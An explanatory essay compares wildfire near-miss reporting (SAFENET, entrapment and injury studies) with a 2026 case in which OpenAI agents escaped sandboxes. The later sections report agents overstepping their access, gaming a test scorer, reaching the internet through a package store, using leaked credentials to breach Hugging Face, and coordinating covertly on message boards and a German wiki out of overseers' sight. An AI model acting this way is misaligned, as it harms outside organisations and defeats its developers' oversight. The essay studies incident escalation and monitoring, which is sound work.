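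In a Facilitated Learning Analysis, a small team interviews the people involved and reconstructs how the situation looked to them at the time, to learn from it rather than to punish anyone. *HRO Review Rattle Snag Incident*, a similar learning review, includes a leader's first-person account of a fire among snags, or standing dead trees. The leader had already pulled people away from at least six burning snags when the crew called to report that three tops had come down very near them. The summary "Tree fall, no injury" would be accurate but would leave out that people had recognised the danger and moved, and were still within reach of it.

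A serious accident investigation is more formal. The National Park Service's report on the Dutch Creek accident, in which a firefighter died, describes how a crew cut a tree it wasn't qualified to cut. If someone files a SAFENET about an event under investigation, the administrator passes it to the investigators and doesn't publish it until they finish. Other crews may therefore wait longest for reports about the worst events, unless the warning reaches them through a quicker channel.

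Much of this material goes to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center, which keeps a public database of incident reviews. The centre's *2025 Incident Review Summary* draws mainly on Rapid Lesson Sharing, learning analyses and investigations, and uses SAFENETs where no full report exists. The centre also collects the cases for an annual list of deaths, entrapments and uses of fire shelters (foil tents that firefighters carry as a last resort). An NWCG committee verifies the list, according to NWCG's *Safety Gram 2022* (2023). One event can produce a SAFENET, a one-page lesson and an investigation, so adding up the channels' totals would count it three times.

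### One report, from the fireline to the website

Report 20240828-0001, published by SAFENET (2024), concerns the Barnes Canyon fire in South Dakota. It gives the time of the event as 7.50 pm on 21 August 2024. The reporter was an engine captain, and the work was line construction, which means clearing a strip of ground to stop the fire. A crew and a bulldozer were involved. The report number suggests that the captain filed it on 28 August, a week later. Under the current protocols, such a report goes through these steps:

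1. The SAFENET administrator removes the names of people, crews and teams, but leaves in the names of the fire, the agency and the local unit.
2. Within 24 hours, the administrator forwards the report to safety representatives of the agencies involved. The state had jurisdiction at Barnes Canyon, so the states' representative should have received this one.
3. The representatives have two working days to review the report and can consult local managers or radio specialists. If they want to delay or reject it, the NWCG's risk management committee has to approve.
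4. The administrator posts the report permanently on a public website.
5. An agency can add a response at any time.

On that timetable, other crews could have read about Barnes Canyon nine days after the event at the earliest, and most of that delay came before the report was filed. SAFENET therefore warns firefighters that filing a report does not replace fixing a problem on the spot.

The weakest part of the process is the agency response, which nobody is required to write and which has no deadline. Under the original 2000 procedure, set out in *SAFENET*, anyone who received a report had to start correcting the problem, write down the action and tell the reporter, if the reporter had given a name. The report then had to reach the regional office within seven days and the national office within 30. According to the current website, agency responses "may take place". The looser wording may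 reflect a change in who reads the report first. In 2000 the preferred recipient was the reporter's own supervisor, who could move a crew that afternoon, whereas a national representative may be far from the hazard.

NWCG's *2011 SAFENET Review* (2012) gives the share of reports to which each agency added a corrective action. The Forest Service did so for 7% of the 59 reports under its jurisdiction, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) for 22% of 18, and the states for 35% of 17. Across all agencies, the percentages work out to about 20 actions for 117 reports, or 17%. The figure covers only problems that needed action above field level, so agencies didn't necessarily ignore the rest. The review doesn't describe the actions or their results.

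An entry under "corrective action" also does not have to be a repair. Wildfire Today's *Helitack crew is extracted as fire approaches* reproduces a near-miss report about a helicopter crew that had to leave quickly when the wind drove a fire towards them. The report's "corrective action" entry begins with the crew's review, in which the manager commended them. Such praise is sensible and may encourage the next crew to leave in time, but an agency that counts corrective actions should count praise and repairs separately.

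### What the reports concern and why the counts mislead

Firefighters filed 68 SAFENETs in 2000, a record 180 in 2005 and 117 in 2011. NASA's undated *SAFENET Data Instructions* give a running total of 2,481, so about 980 were filed after 2011. The closest national figures for recent years come from the Lessons Learned Center and also cover other reporting channels. The centre received more than 196 incident reports and lessons in 2024, according to EMR-ISAC's *Lessons learned from wildland fire operations in 2024* (2025). It collected information on more than 130 incidents in 2025.

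None of these figures can serve as an accident rate. SAFENET filings fell by a quarter between 2010 and 2011, from 155 to 117, although fire activity in the Southwest increased. Nearly all of the drop came from the BLM, which had promoted reporting in 2010. Its staff's filings rose from 30 to 68 that year, then fell to 31 in 2011.

The 2011 review also suggests that the Field Card, a new pocket-sized version of the form, may have lowered the count. Firefighters hand the card to a supervisor or safety officer, who should deal with the problem locally. Forwarding it to the national office is optional, and the office received only three cards that year. In the national figures, a fire camp that fixes every reported problem by the next morning's briefing could therefore look the same as one where nobody reports anything.

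Safety reports can come from many places and agencies and still leave out the same kinds of incidents. The SAFENET review for 2000 called the first 68 reports a representative sample of the fire community because they came from such a variety of sources. But if crews everywhere readily report broken radios and rarely report their own mistakes, reports from every state will include too few mistakes. The 2011 review contains an example of underreporting, a report that a bulldozer operator had been through a burnover (the fire passed over the machine), suffered minor injuries and told nobody.

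People filing a report can tick several contributing factors. In 2011, they ticked communications in 56 reports, human factors in 51, equipment in 26 and fire behaviour in only 15. Many of the communications reports describe failed radio repeaters, or state and federal crews on the same fire who could not reach each other by radio. A failed repeater rarely hurts anyone by itself, but it removes a safeguard because a lookout then can't warn the crew below.

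The reports range from boots held together with tape to a test burn that temporarily trapped firefighters. The original form had no box for actual or potential severity, so each of these would count as one report. Reviewers had to deal with "imminent danger" immediately and everything else as soon as possible. That rule is workable for the person who receives a report, but it gives a later analyst nothing to sort the reports by.

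Percentages from the reviews need checking too. According to the 2011 review, communications rose from 24% of reports in 2010 to 48% in 2011, while the number of such reports fell from 58 to 56. But 58 of the 155 reports in 2010 is 37%. The 24% was probably a share of all the boxes ticked, not of all the reports. As a share of reports in both years, communications rose from 37% to 48%, mostly because there were fewer reports of other kinds.

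The categories also split up a single hazard. Firefighters often burn the vegetation between their line and the main fire, which can trap another crew if nobody warns them. Eight of the examples in the 2011 review describe dangerous or badly coordinated burning of this kind, although some may concern the same event. The review lists them under five headings: decision making, leadership, situational awareness, performance and risk assessment. Someone who read only the totals would see a general problem with human factors and miss this specific one, which a rule about radio calls before ignition might reduce.

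### Searching the text with NASA's tools

Software can help bring such reports together. NASA has used part of the SAFENET database to train and demonstrate MIKA, its toolkit for analysing text such as accident reports. One method, topic modelling, finds words that tend to occur in the same reports. A person labels a group of words such as "snag, top, fell, crew" as a hazard, and the software then picks out the reports that contain those words. Another method uses a language model, trained on passages in which people have marked the causes, failures and effects, to mark them in new reports.

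NASA's instructions cover downloading and combining the reports but include no accuracy figures, so a fire agency should test the tools on its own reports before relying on them. Suppose an analyst reads 200 reports and finds 40 about falling trees. The software flags 50, and 30 of those are about falling trees. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 60%, and its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 75%. Falling trees kill people, so the ten missed reports matter more than the 20 false alarms, which an analyst can dismiss in a few minutes.

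Word-based methods have particular trouble with near-misses, because a report that a tree hit someone contains nearly the same words as a report that a crew refused to work under one. A trend found this way has the same weakness as the raw counts.

### What 166 burnovers had in common

US firefighters learn to watch for conditions that investigators found at earlier fatal fires. A well-known list of these conditions came from a study of 67 fatal and 31 near-fatal fires between 1926 and 1976. It includes small fires or quiet parts of large ones, light fuels such as grass, sudden wind changes, and fires running uphill. Page, Freeborn and colleagues checked how often entrapments match such conditions in *A Classification of US Wildland Firefighter Entrapments* (2019).

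*A review of US wildland firefighter entrapments*, which they published the same year, had found that the way agencies reported and stored the facts made quantitative study difficult. In that review they had also assembled their own database, from which they now took 166 burnovers between 1981 and 2017. These burnovers involved 1,202 people and killed 117. For each one, they collected nine measures of fire danger, vegetation and terrain, such as the slope and how that day's fire danger compared with the location's history.

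They then sorted the burnovers with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with a set number of centre points and assigns each burnover to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of its burnovers, reassigns them, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Page and colleagues judged the result by the silhouette score, which for each burnover is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is its average distance from the others in its own group and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they run into each other. The average was 0.15. Two other methods did worse, at 0.12 and 0.10, but 0.15 is still low, so the four groups are better treated as convenient descriptions than as distinct kinds of entrapment.

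Page and colleagues also estimated how many US wildfires started under conditions like those of each group. Dividing a group's share of entrapments by its share of fires roughly indicates whether entrapments are unusually common under those conditions.

| Group | Entrapments | Average slope | Share of entrapments | Share of wildfires | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fire danger | 15 | 3° | 9% | 16% | 0.6 |
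| High danger, steep slope | 37 | 18° | 22% | 6% | 3.7 |
| High danger, little tree cover | 63 | 5° | 38% | 17% | 2.2 |
| High danger, dense tree cover | 51 | 6° | 31% | 61% | 0.5 |

Page and colleagues stress that entrapments also happen on flat ground and when fire danger is low. In the table, 129 of the 166 entrapments fall into groups with average slopes of 6 degrees or less. A crew that has a close call on a flat field in mild weather therefore can't assume it was a fluke.

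But the old warnings still have value. The steep group had about seven times as many entrapments per fire as the group with dense tree cover. Three-quarters of all entrapments happened when one of the main fire danger measures was above its local 85th percentile, a level that only 15% of days exceed. Firefighters are also busier on such days, which explains some of the difference. The low-danger group had one or two deaths among its 15 entrapments, although the study found no statistically significant difference in deaths between the groups.

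The ratios are approximate because they use conditions where and when each fire began, though many entrapments happened days later and miles away, and they don't account for how many firefighters were present. Page and colleagues also left out near-misses, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in them. As a result, the study shows where fire overran people, but not what distinguished those crews from others who escaped in the same conditions.

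### Severe injuries by activity and hazard

Fire itself causes only part of the harm. As Page and colleagues note in their review, vehicle and aircraft accidents kill more US wildland firefighters than entrapments do. Belval, Pietruszka and Viktora (2025), in *The price of doing business*, looked at severe injuries of every kind, using weekly summaries that the Forest Service compiles for its managers. An injury counted as severe if it led to emergency transport, a hospital admission or death. They found 465 among the agency's employees and contractors between March 2019 and the end of 2023. (The abstract has 435, which happens to be the number without the 30 aviation injuries.)

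Belval and Pietruszka classified each injury by activity, hazard and outcome. They scored the outcome on a scale that rises tenfold at each step:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| No treatment needed | 0.1 |
| Treated and released | 1 |
| One or two days in hospital, or follow-up care | 10 |
| Longer hospital stay, or surgery | 100 |
| Life-altering injury | 1,000 |
| Death | 10,000 |

Work on the fireline accounted for 137 injuries, or 29%. Aviation accounted for 6% of injuries but eight of the 14 deaths. The average severity score for aviation injuries was more than ten times the average for all other injuries, and they were also more severe in a statistical model that accounted for the type of fire. The study found no significant difference in severity among the other activities. Vehicle accidents were the most common combination of activity and hazard.

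An average on this scale mostly reflects the share of injuries that were fatal. The eight aviation deaths contribute 80,000 points, and the other 22 aviation injuries together add less than about a hundredth of that. Slips and falls in camp or during project work average 1,590 points, about what one death among six or seven injuries would produce. An agency shouldn't conclude from that average that walking around camp is more dangerous than cutting fireline.

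The results on trees are more useful for judging near-misses. Trees that fell on their own injured nearly twice as many people as trees that someone was felling, and the injuries scored more than ten times as high on average, partly because of one death and one life-altering injury. The numbers are closer in the Lessons Learned Center's records for 2025, with 14 strikes away from felling work and 12 during it. Ten of the 12 strikes during felling hit the sawyer. A sawyer has at least chosen the tree and planned an escape route, whereas people digging under a snag may not be watching it. Reports of trees falling on their own near a crew therefore deserve a high rating, even when the tree lands well clear.

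Forest Service staff guess that the weekly summaries capture between 30% and 80% of severe injuries, so the true number could be from about 580 to 1,550. Belval and colleagues calculate a minimum rate on large fires of 0.00006 severe injuries per person per day. That is six for every 100,000 days worked, although the article mistakenly says six for every 10,000. They had no record of the time people spent on each activity, so they couldn't say whether an hour in a helicopter is more dangerous than an hour on the fire line.

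Even official injury counts can be badly incomplete. The status reports that managers file on large fires record about 0.0006 injuries of all kinds per person per day. Belval and colleagues found five large incidents, each with more than 19,500 person-days of work, for which non-federal agencies had reported no injuries. At the average rate, each should have had about 12. If injuries occur independently, the chance that any one of these incidents had none is roughly 1 in 120,000, so it is far more likely that injuries occurred and nobody recorded them.

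### Whether the records have changed practice

The clearest documented changes followed deaths. The *Hazard Abatement Plan* (2002) came after the Thirtymile fire, which killed four firefighters in Washington state in 2001. The plan required managers to check compliance through daily contact with the people in charge of fires, sent specialist teams to monitor safety, and added training on fatigue and rest. There is no comparable record of changes that followed near-miss reports. Agencies may well have replaced radios or moved camps because of a SAFENET report, but the annual reviews don't link individual reports to specific changes.

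Fatigue was still a problem ten years after Thirtymile. Three of the examples in the 2011 SAFENET review concern crews that worked longer than the rest rules allow. A clear limit gives firefighters something specific to report, so these examples don't prove that the plan failed. But if people are still reporting the same breach a decade later, an agency should ask why supervisors keep breaking the rules before it orders more training. The cause may be a shortage of crews, for example.

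The *National Snag Hazard Report* proposed more training, a flyer, a video and further research to address the danger of falling snags (standing dead trees). These measures help people notice snags, but noticing one isn't always enough. On the Aggie Creek fire in 2025, a supervisor and a safety officer noticed and discussed a snag beside the sleeping area but had no means of removing it. It fell at four in the morning and hit a sleeping firefighter. The Lessons Learned Center advises clearing all hazards from sleeping areas, whatever the effort. The people at Aggie Creek couldn't do that, so a more practical rule would be to move the beds.

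Belval and colleagues reach a similar view from the injury data. They write that individual care would have done little to prevent most of the injuries, such as those from hidden pits of hot ash or trees that fall on their own. Agencies could reduce these injuries only by deciding how much risk they will accept and sending fewer people into such places, and lessons addressed to firefighters don't replace that decision.

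In a September 2023 SAFENET report, a crew in Oregon describes refusing to build line along a fire's edge because the ground was steep, trees and rocks were falling, and medics would have had trouble reaching the crew. The crew proposed burning from a ridge instead. By its account, a supervisor replied that the managers would "find someone who will", and on 4 September a contract crew went down the first line that the original crew had refused. The report gives only the original crew's side, and the NWCG doesn't vouch for the accuracy of any SAFENET report.

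Refusals still deserve more weight than most reports in which nobody was hurt. Experienced people judged the potential severity before they knew the outcome, so outcome bias can't have affected their judgment. Under standard guidance for US firefighters, a supervisor who offers a refused assignment to another crew should tell that crew that someone turned it down and why. A safety officer could check within the hour whether that had happened, whereas a report would get through SAFENET only after the replacement crew had finished the job or been hurt.

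The worst case of this delay was the Steep Corner fire in Idaho, where a falling tree killed a young firefighter in August 2012. The day before, a hotshot crew, one of the most highly trained kinds of hand crew, had refused to work on the fire because of falling trees and other hazards. According to Wildfire Today, the crew filed its SAFENET report three days after the refusal, two days after the death. The time between a warning and an accident can be even shorter. *Missouri Ridge Fire Falling Snag* describes a near-miss while a sawyer was cutting the third tree of the day and an accident on the fifth, so only someone at the scene could have stopped the work in between.

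Fear of blame probably keeps other warnings out of the system. NWCG promises on its *SAFENET* page that nobody will be punished for filing a report. That protection is narrower than what NASA's aviation system gives pilots, because it doesn't cover the mistake being reported. Removing names may not hide the reporter either. The Barnes Canyon report still shows the fire, the date, the time and that an engine captain wrote it, and there can't have been many engine captains on a newly discovered fire. Agencies could publish the lesson without the job title, and readers who weren't on the fire would lose little.

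Death and entrapment figures are too small to show whether reporting has helped. The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center recorded 155 deaths in the ten years to 2025, including 12 in 2025. If nothing had changed, chance would produce 12 or fewer in about one year in five. Many deaths also have little to do with the hazards most often reported to SAFENET. According to the Center's *2024 Incident Review Summary*, six of that year's 11 deaths were medical, a category that includes heart attacks. Recorded entrapments fell from 14 in 2024 to five in 2025, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the Center seems to have received fewer reports overall.

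An agency could learn more by following up on a sample of reports than by waiting for the death rate to rise or fall. It could take 50 SAFENETs about potentially fatal hazards, ask the local units a year later what had changed, and send someone to check. That would show how many reports led to a repair, how many led only to a briefing, and how many hazards, such as dead standing trees, were still there.

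## The early signs before the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face

Public fire records rarely show who received a warning, how they interpreted it and whom they told. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a record in August 2026 that shows some of this for a breach in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own by running commands and reading the results.) People at OpenAI had seen parts of the same behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the breach, when it had done no known harm.

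Three accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline, and a shorter version for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the third, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days they had spent at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations.

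OpenAI limited the outsiders to events between June 26 and July 13. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation, and the outsiders did not see the company's report before publication. Their account is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but OpenAI is the only source on who knew what in May and June. Wijk and colleagues also write that they kept in mind while drafting that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, though they stand by their conclusions.

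### How the agents got past their isolation

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of these had no internet access, and OpenAI did not intend agents on separate tasks to communicate. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store, Artifactory. The store could reach the internet, and the agents shared it and could leave files in it, so it was a possible route both to the internet and to other agents.

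Some agents looked for a route because OpenAI had accidentally given them impossible tasks. On May 8, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to make the store fetch them, failed, and left a stray file behind.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time | Response | What did not get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None | Nobody had anything to pass on |
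| May 26 | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time | OpenAI describes no rating or action | Leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's internal research network | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | They advised that the test need not stop | The same leaders did not know about the board these staff had found |
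| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Incident responders | They opened a security incident, then repaired and rebuilt the store | Nobody connected the failure with the earlier observations |
| July 8–10 | Regained internet access, set up a new board and found Hugging Face credentials | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | None | Nobody had anything to pass on |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16 | Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were |
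| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Security staff, after an automatic alert | They began stopping the tests and made the link to Hugging Face the next day | |

### What the team saw in late May

The May 12 note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by following tips on the board.

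The same day, agents on an unrelated job with limited web access found six login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The agents used them to create pages on Hugging Face and a relay for their own web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity with the July breach. It was still a close precursor, because agents were using strangers' credentials on the same company's site more than six weeks before the breach.

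OpenAI says that the internal team observed an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access", but not whether the team saw the credentials. It also doesn't identify the team or say how seriously they took the matter or whom they told. So the public record has the least detail about the point where escalation first failed. OpenAI also judges the early signals differently in its two documents. The technical report says some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

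Delay may also have made the hazard worse. A near-miss with a falling dead tree doesn't make the next tree more likely to fall, but OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. The model behind most of the July breach was in training while the message board and the internet route were open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs, it found that agents had probed their surroundings out of bounds more often as training went on, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. An early response might therefore have changed the model as well as closing the route.

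### The alert of June 27 and the outage of July 4

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The next day, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the test and worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue.

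OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps an agent scanning a network during a hacking test looked like an agent doing its job. If so, the test made the warning sign look ordinary, much as years of foam strikes had made one more strike look ordinary to shuttle managers. The agents had permission to attack a particular target in the test, but not the store.

The agents' traffic brought the store down late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5 and found accounts and software that no employee had put there. They opened a security incident but in practice treated it as an infrastructure fault. They worked quickly and competently, taking the store offline, revoking credentials, blocking the weak points they knew of and telling the store's developer about the flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on July 7.

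The repair closed one route to the internet but didn't change the agents' behaviour. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had got back onto the internet through another weakness in the rebuilt store. The earliest test runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started only about three hours before.

OpenAI says that the message board was not apparent on July 5 to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But its staff had identified such a board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in late May. The company had the reports but failed to connect them. A rule like the EU's six-month rule for recurring incidents at banks would have grouped these three incidents, which happened within about 40 days. The responders might then have asked why agents kept doing this, as well as how they had got in.

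### The breach and its discovery

On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task created a new message board and asked for help. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer did not check how they had obtained each answer, although they believed it would, and many could have passed days earlier with answers they had already worked out.

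On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. On July 11, agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. By July 12, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

The breach could have gone further. At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the stop was probably luck. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

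The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The July 19 alert concerned a separate attack, in which agents were taking over OpenAI's research systems. While investigating it, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's store in its own records, so it might eventually have linked the attack to OpenAI without OpenAI's alert.

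### Scoring the late-May observation

To score the late-May observation fairly, a rater has to ignore everything that happened afterwards. The rater knows that an agent had used an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have, but doesn't know about the Hugging Face credentials.

The ARMS method from aviation scores an incident by the most credible accident it could have led to and the barriers that remained. The barriers separating the agents from the internet and from each other had failed, and the agents' training had not kept them within their limits. Staff could still notice and stop a run, and they had noticed at least once. Outside organisations also had their own security, which OpenAI didn't control.

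ARMS designed its severity levels for injuries and damaged aircraft. In the table's adapted version, a spoiled test result is minor and a break-in at another organisation is major, so the scores are useful only for comparing the three views.

| View of the late-May observation | Most credible accident | Remaining barriers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | An agent copies an answer from a public web page and spoils a test result | Limited | 4 |
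| Middle | An agent breaks into one outside organisation to find an answer | Minimal | 101 |
| Severe | An agent breaks into one outside organisation to find an answer | Not effective | 500 |

The middle score is the most reasonable. These agents had no permission to be on the internet at all, so at least one control had failed. If an answer was behind a login, a break-in was only one more step of the same kind, and a rater could see that without imagining 700 agents working together. The relaxed view is still understandable. OpenAI says that the vast majority of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of the code, and a rater who had seen dozens of such cases would expect another.

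The difference between 4 and 101 depends mostly on what the agents did once they were online. Someone could have checked this, and the rating should have stayed provisional until they had. A search of that day's web traffic might have shown the agents using strangers' Hugging Face credentials, which would have made the relaxed view hard to defend.

A score of 101 would have justified telling the people responsible for containment, closing the store's route to the internet, and leaving a record that the people who responded on June 27 and July 5 could find. It would not have required OpenAI to stop training.

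### How many similar observations came to nothing?

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. A defender of the staff could reply that these signs stand out only in hindsight. Investigators who work backwards from an accident will nearly always find a warning. If OpenAI's teams saw hundreds of odd things every month, the late-May observation may have looked like the rest.

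Some evidence supports this reply. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem that it constantly has to patch. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents made up results, escaped from a test or worked against what their users wanted. But neither source reports how often OpenAI's staff saw agents both reach a forbidden network and exchange messages, or what happened next, and the reply can't be properly judged without that information.

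The answer affects some decisions more than others. Suppose OpenAI paused work for two days after each such observation, about as long as it paused its cyber tests in July. With five observations a year, the pauses would take ten days, which would be worth it to prevent a breach. With 500, they would take 1,000 days, which is impossible. But if an analyst spent an hour on each observation, checking the logs and telling the containment team, even 500 would take only about a quarter of one person's working year. So a high number would excuse OpenAI for not pausing in May, but not for failing to tell anyone.

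But counting every case alike could mislead. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while the serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Nobody had this comparison in June, because OpenAI made it only after the breach, with better tools.

OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many such observations its staff made between March and July, and what they did about each. It could also mix the late-May observation with fifty others from those months, remove any information about later events, and ask outside raters to score them all. If the raters scored the late-May observation near the middle, the objection would hold for May.

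It would still be a weak defence of what happened later. By June 27, responders had linked a message board to scanning of the internal network. By July 5, they knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared system. OpenAI probably did not have many events like that.

### OpenAI's test of its newer monitor

A chain-of-thought monitor is an AI system that reads another model's written reasoning and actions and flags anything concerning. Before July, OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not run them on the tests that led to the breach. The company claims that the monitor it has since deployed would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

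OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it. OpenAI says that, for its review of past runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. It is unclear how much of that tuning the deployed monitor shares. If it shares a lot, the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different kind of incident.

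OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the test. Wijk and colleagues say the July tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, 30,000 harmless runs would produce 30 false pages. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders would have half an hour to clear each severe page or pause the work. After 30 false pages, staff may not read the next one carefully.

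A day's warning would have been enough to stop the runs, although agents might already have been online for two days by then. But people had two weeks' warning on June 27 and six days' on July 5. Both times, an automatic alert worked and staff investigated within about a day. A new monitor makes it more likely that someone hears about dangerous behaviour, but the failures of May, June and early July happened after someone had heard about it. A better test would therefore give realistic alerts to on-call staff and count how many of them stop the run.

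Another OpenAI test suggests a barrier that is easier to add. The company found that agents taking ExploitGym could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers. This result is also unverified, but another developer could check it without waiting for an accident.

### The messages on a German wiki

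While one group of agents left notes in OpenAI's store, another left them on the public internet. On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report about DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). The agents seem to have been working on web research tasks, so they had permission to browse. They used the site to swap test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

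OpenAI agents began posting on a German wiki in May. Published counts range from more than 15,000 edits (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*) to more than 18,000 posts (The Indian Express, *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times*). When a moderator started deleting the pages in June, agents made backup copies. Some also impersonated moderators.

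OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. The company said it had considered the activity similar to misalignment already described in its safety reports. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it a day after making the connection, but saw the wiki activity as another example of behaviour it had documented in research on its own coding agents and in its safety notes for the GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the breach and would not have belonged in a report on it.

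This position has some merit, since the site was open to anyone, the damage was small, and a company that announced every stray edit by an agent would bury readers in announcements. But both of OpenAI's reasons leave out potential severity. Whether anyone breached a system concerns only what had already happened. Similarity to earlier cases is a reason to spend less time studying the behaviour, but it's also evidence that earlier fixes haven't worked. A general statement that models sometimes behave this way doesn't help a moderator find out who is filling his site or prompt other site owners to check theirs.

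Critics object most to OpenAI's silence. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, Reuters reported that some employees wanted to investigate closely and met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denies the claim about its legal team. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that officials had known for weeks and that OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited. The company conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand". The EU code of practice it had signed was little help because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes, the wiki incident did not fit cleanly into either of the code's categories.

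Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, complains instead that outsiders found the posts by searching the open web and that no monitoring had caught them. This may be partly unfair to OpenAI, because someone there may have found the posts first. The Indian Express reports that internet addresses associated with the company visited the wiki in June and that the number of posts then fell sharply.

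If so, OpenAI had another warning before the outage of July 4. The researchers think the model on the wiki was different from the one that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who compared the wiki with the notes in the store would have seen two groups of agents using shared spaces as message boards, and would have had less reason to blame one piece of software. But the researchers could read only what the agents posted, and their evidence doesn't establish who at OpenAI understood what in June.

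Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had found a dozen more affected sites, with activity before and after the period in the first report. If none of it led to a serious breach, that would strengthen the argument that the late-May observation was one of many. But OpenAI still hasn't published its own count, so outsiders have to estimate it from the traces the agents left in public.

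## How AI developers rate and escalate minor incidents

OpenAI had published one such count before the breach, for a narrower group of agents. In March 2026 it described a chain-of-thought monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor, an AI model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read everything an agent had seen, written and done in a session. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported results covering five months and tens of millions of sessions.

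| Severity | Sessions flagged | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, meant for rare cases such as coherent scheming (a model secretly following a plan of its own) | None in real use | Nothing to review |
| Moderate | About 1,000, many of them from red-teaming | Safety and security teams reviewed them |
| Lower | No figure reported | Not reported |

In red-teaming, staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, so the 1,000 alerts are not a count of incidents. The alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to look at each one. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor rated no more than 1 session in 20,000 as moderate.

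That could mean the agents seldom misbehaved, or that the monitor needed a lot of evidence before it rated a session moderate. The number of lower-rated sessions, and what people found when they read some of them, would help show which is true. Those sessions could easily include an event that looks harmless on its own, like the one in May when an agent left a note in OpenAI's package store asking for a missing file.

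OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others they did not report. This check is useful, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence. With 100 reports, the limit would be 3%. Employees can also report only what they notice, so an agent that hides its behaviour well may get past both them and the monitor.

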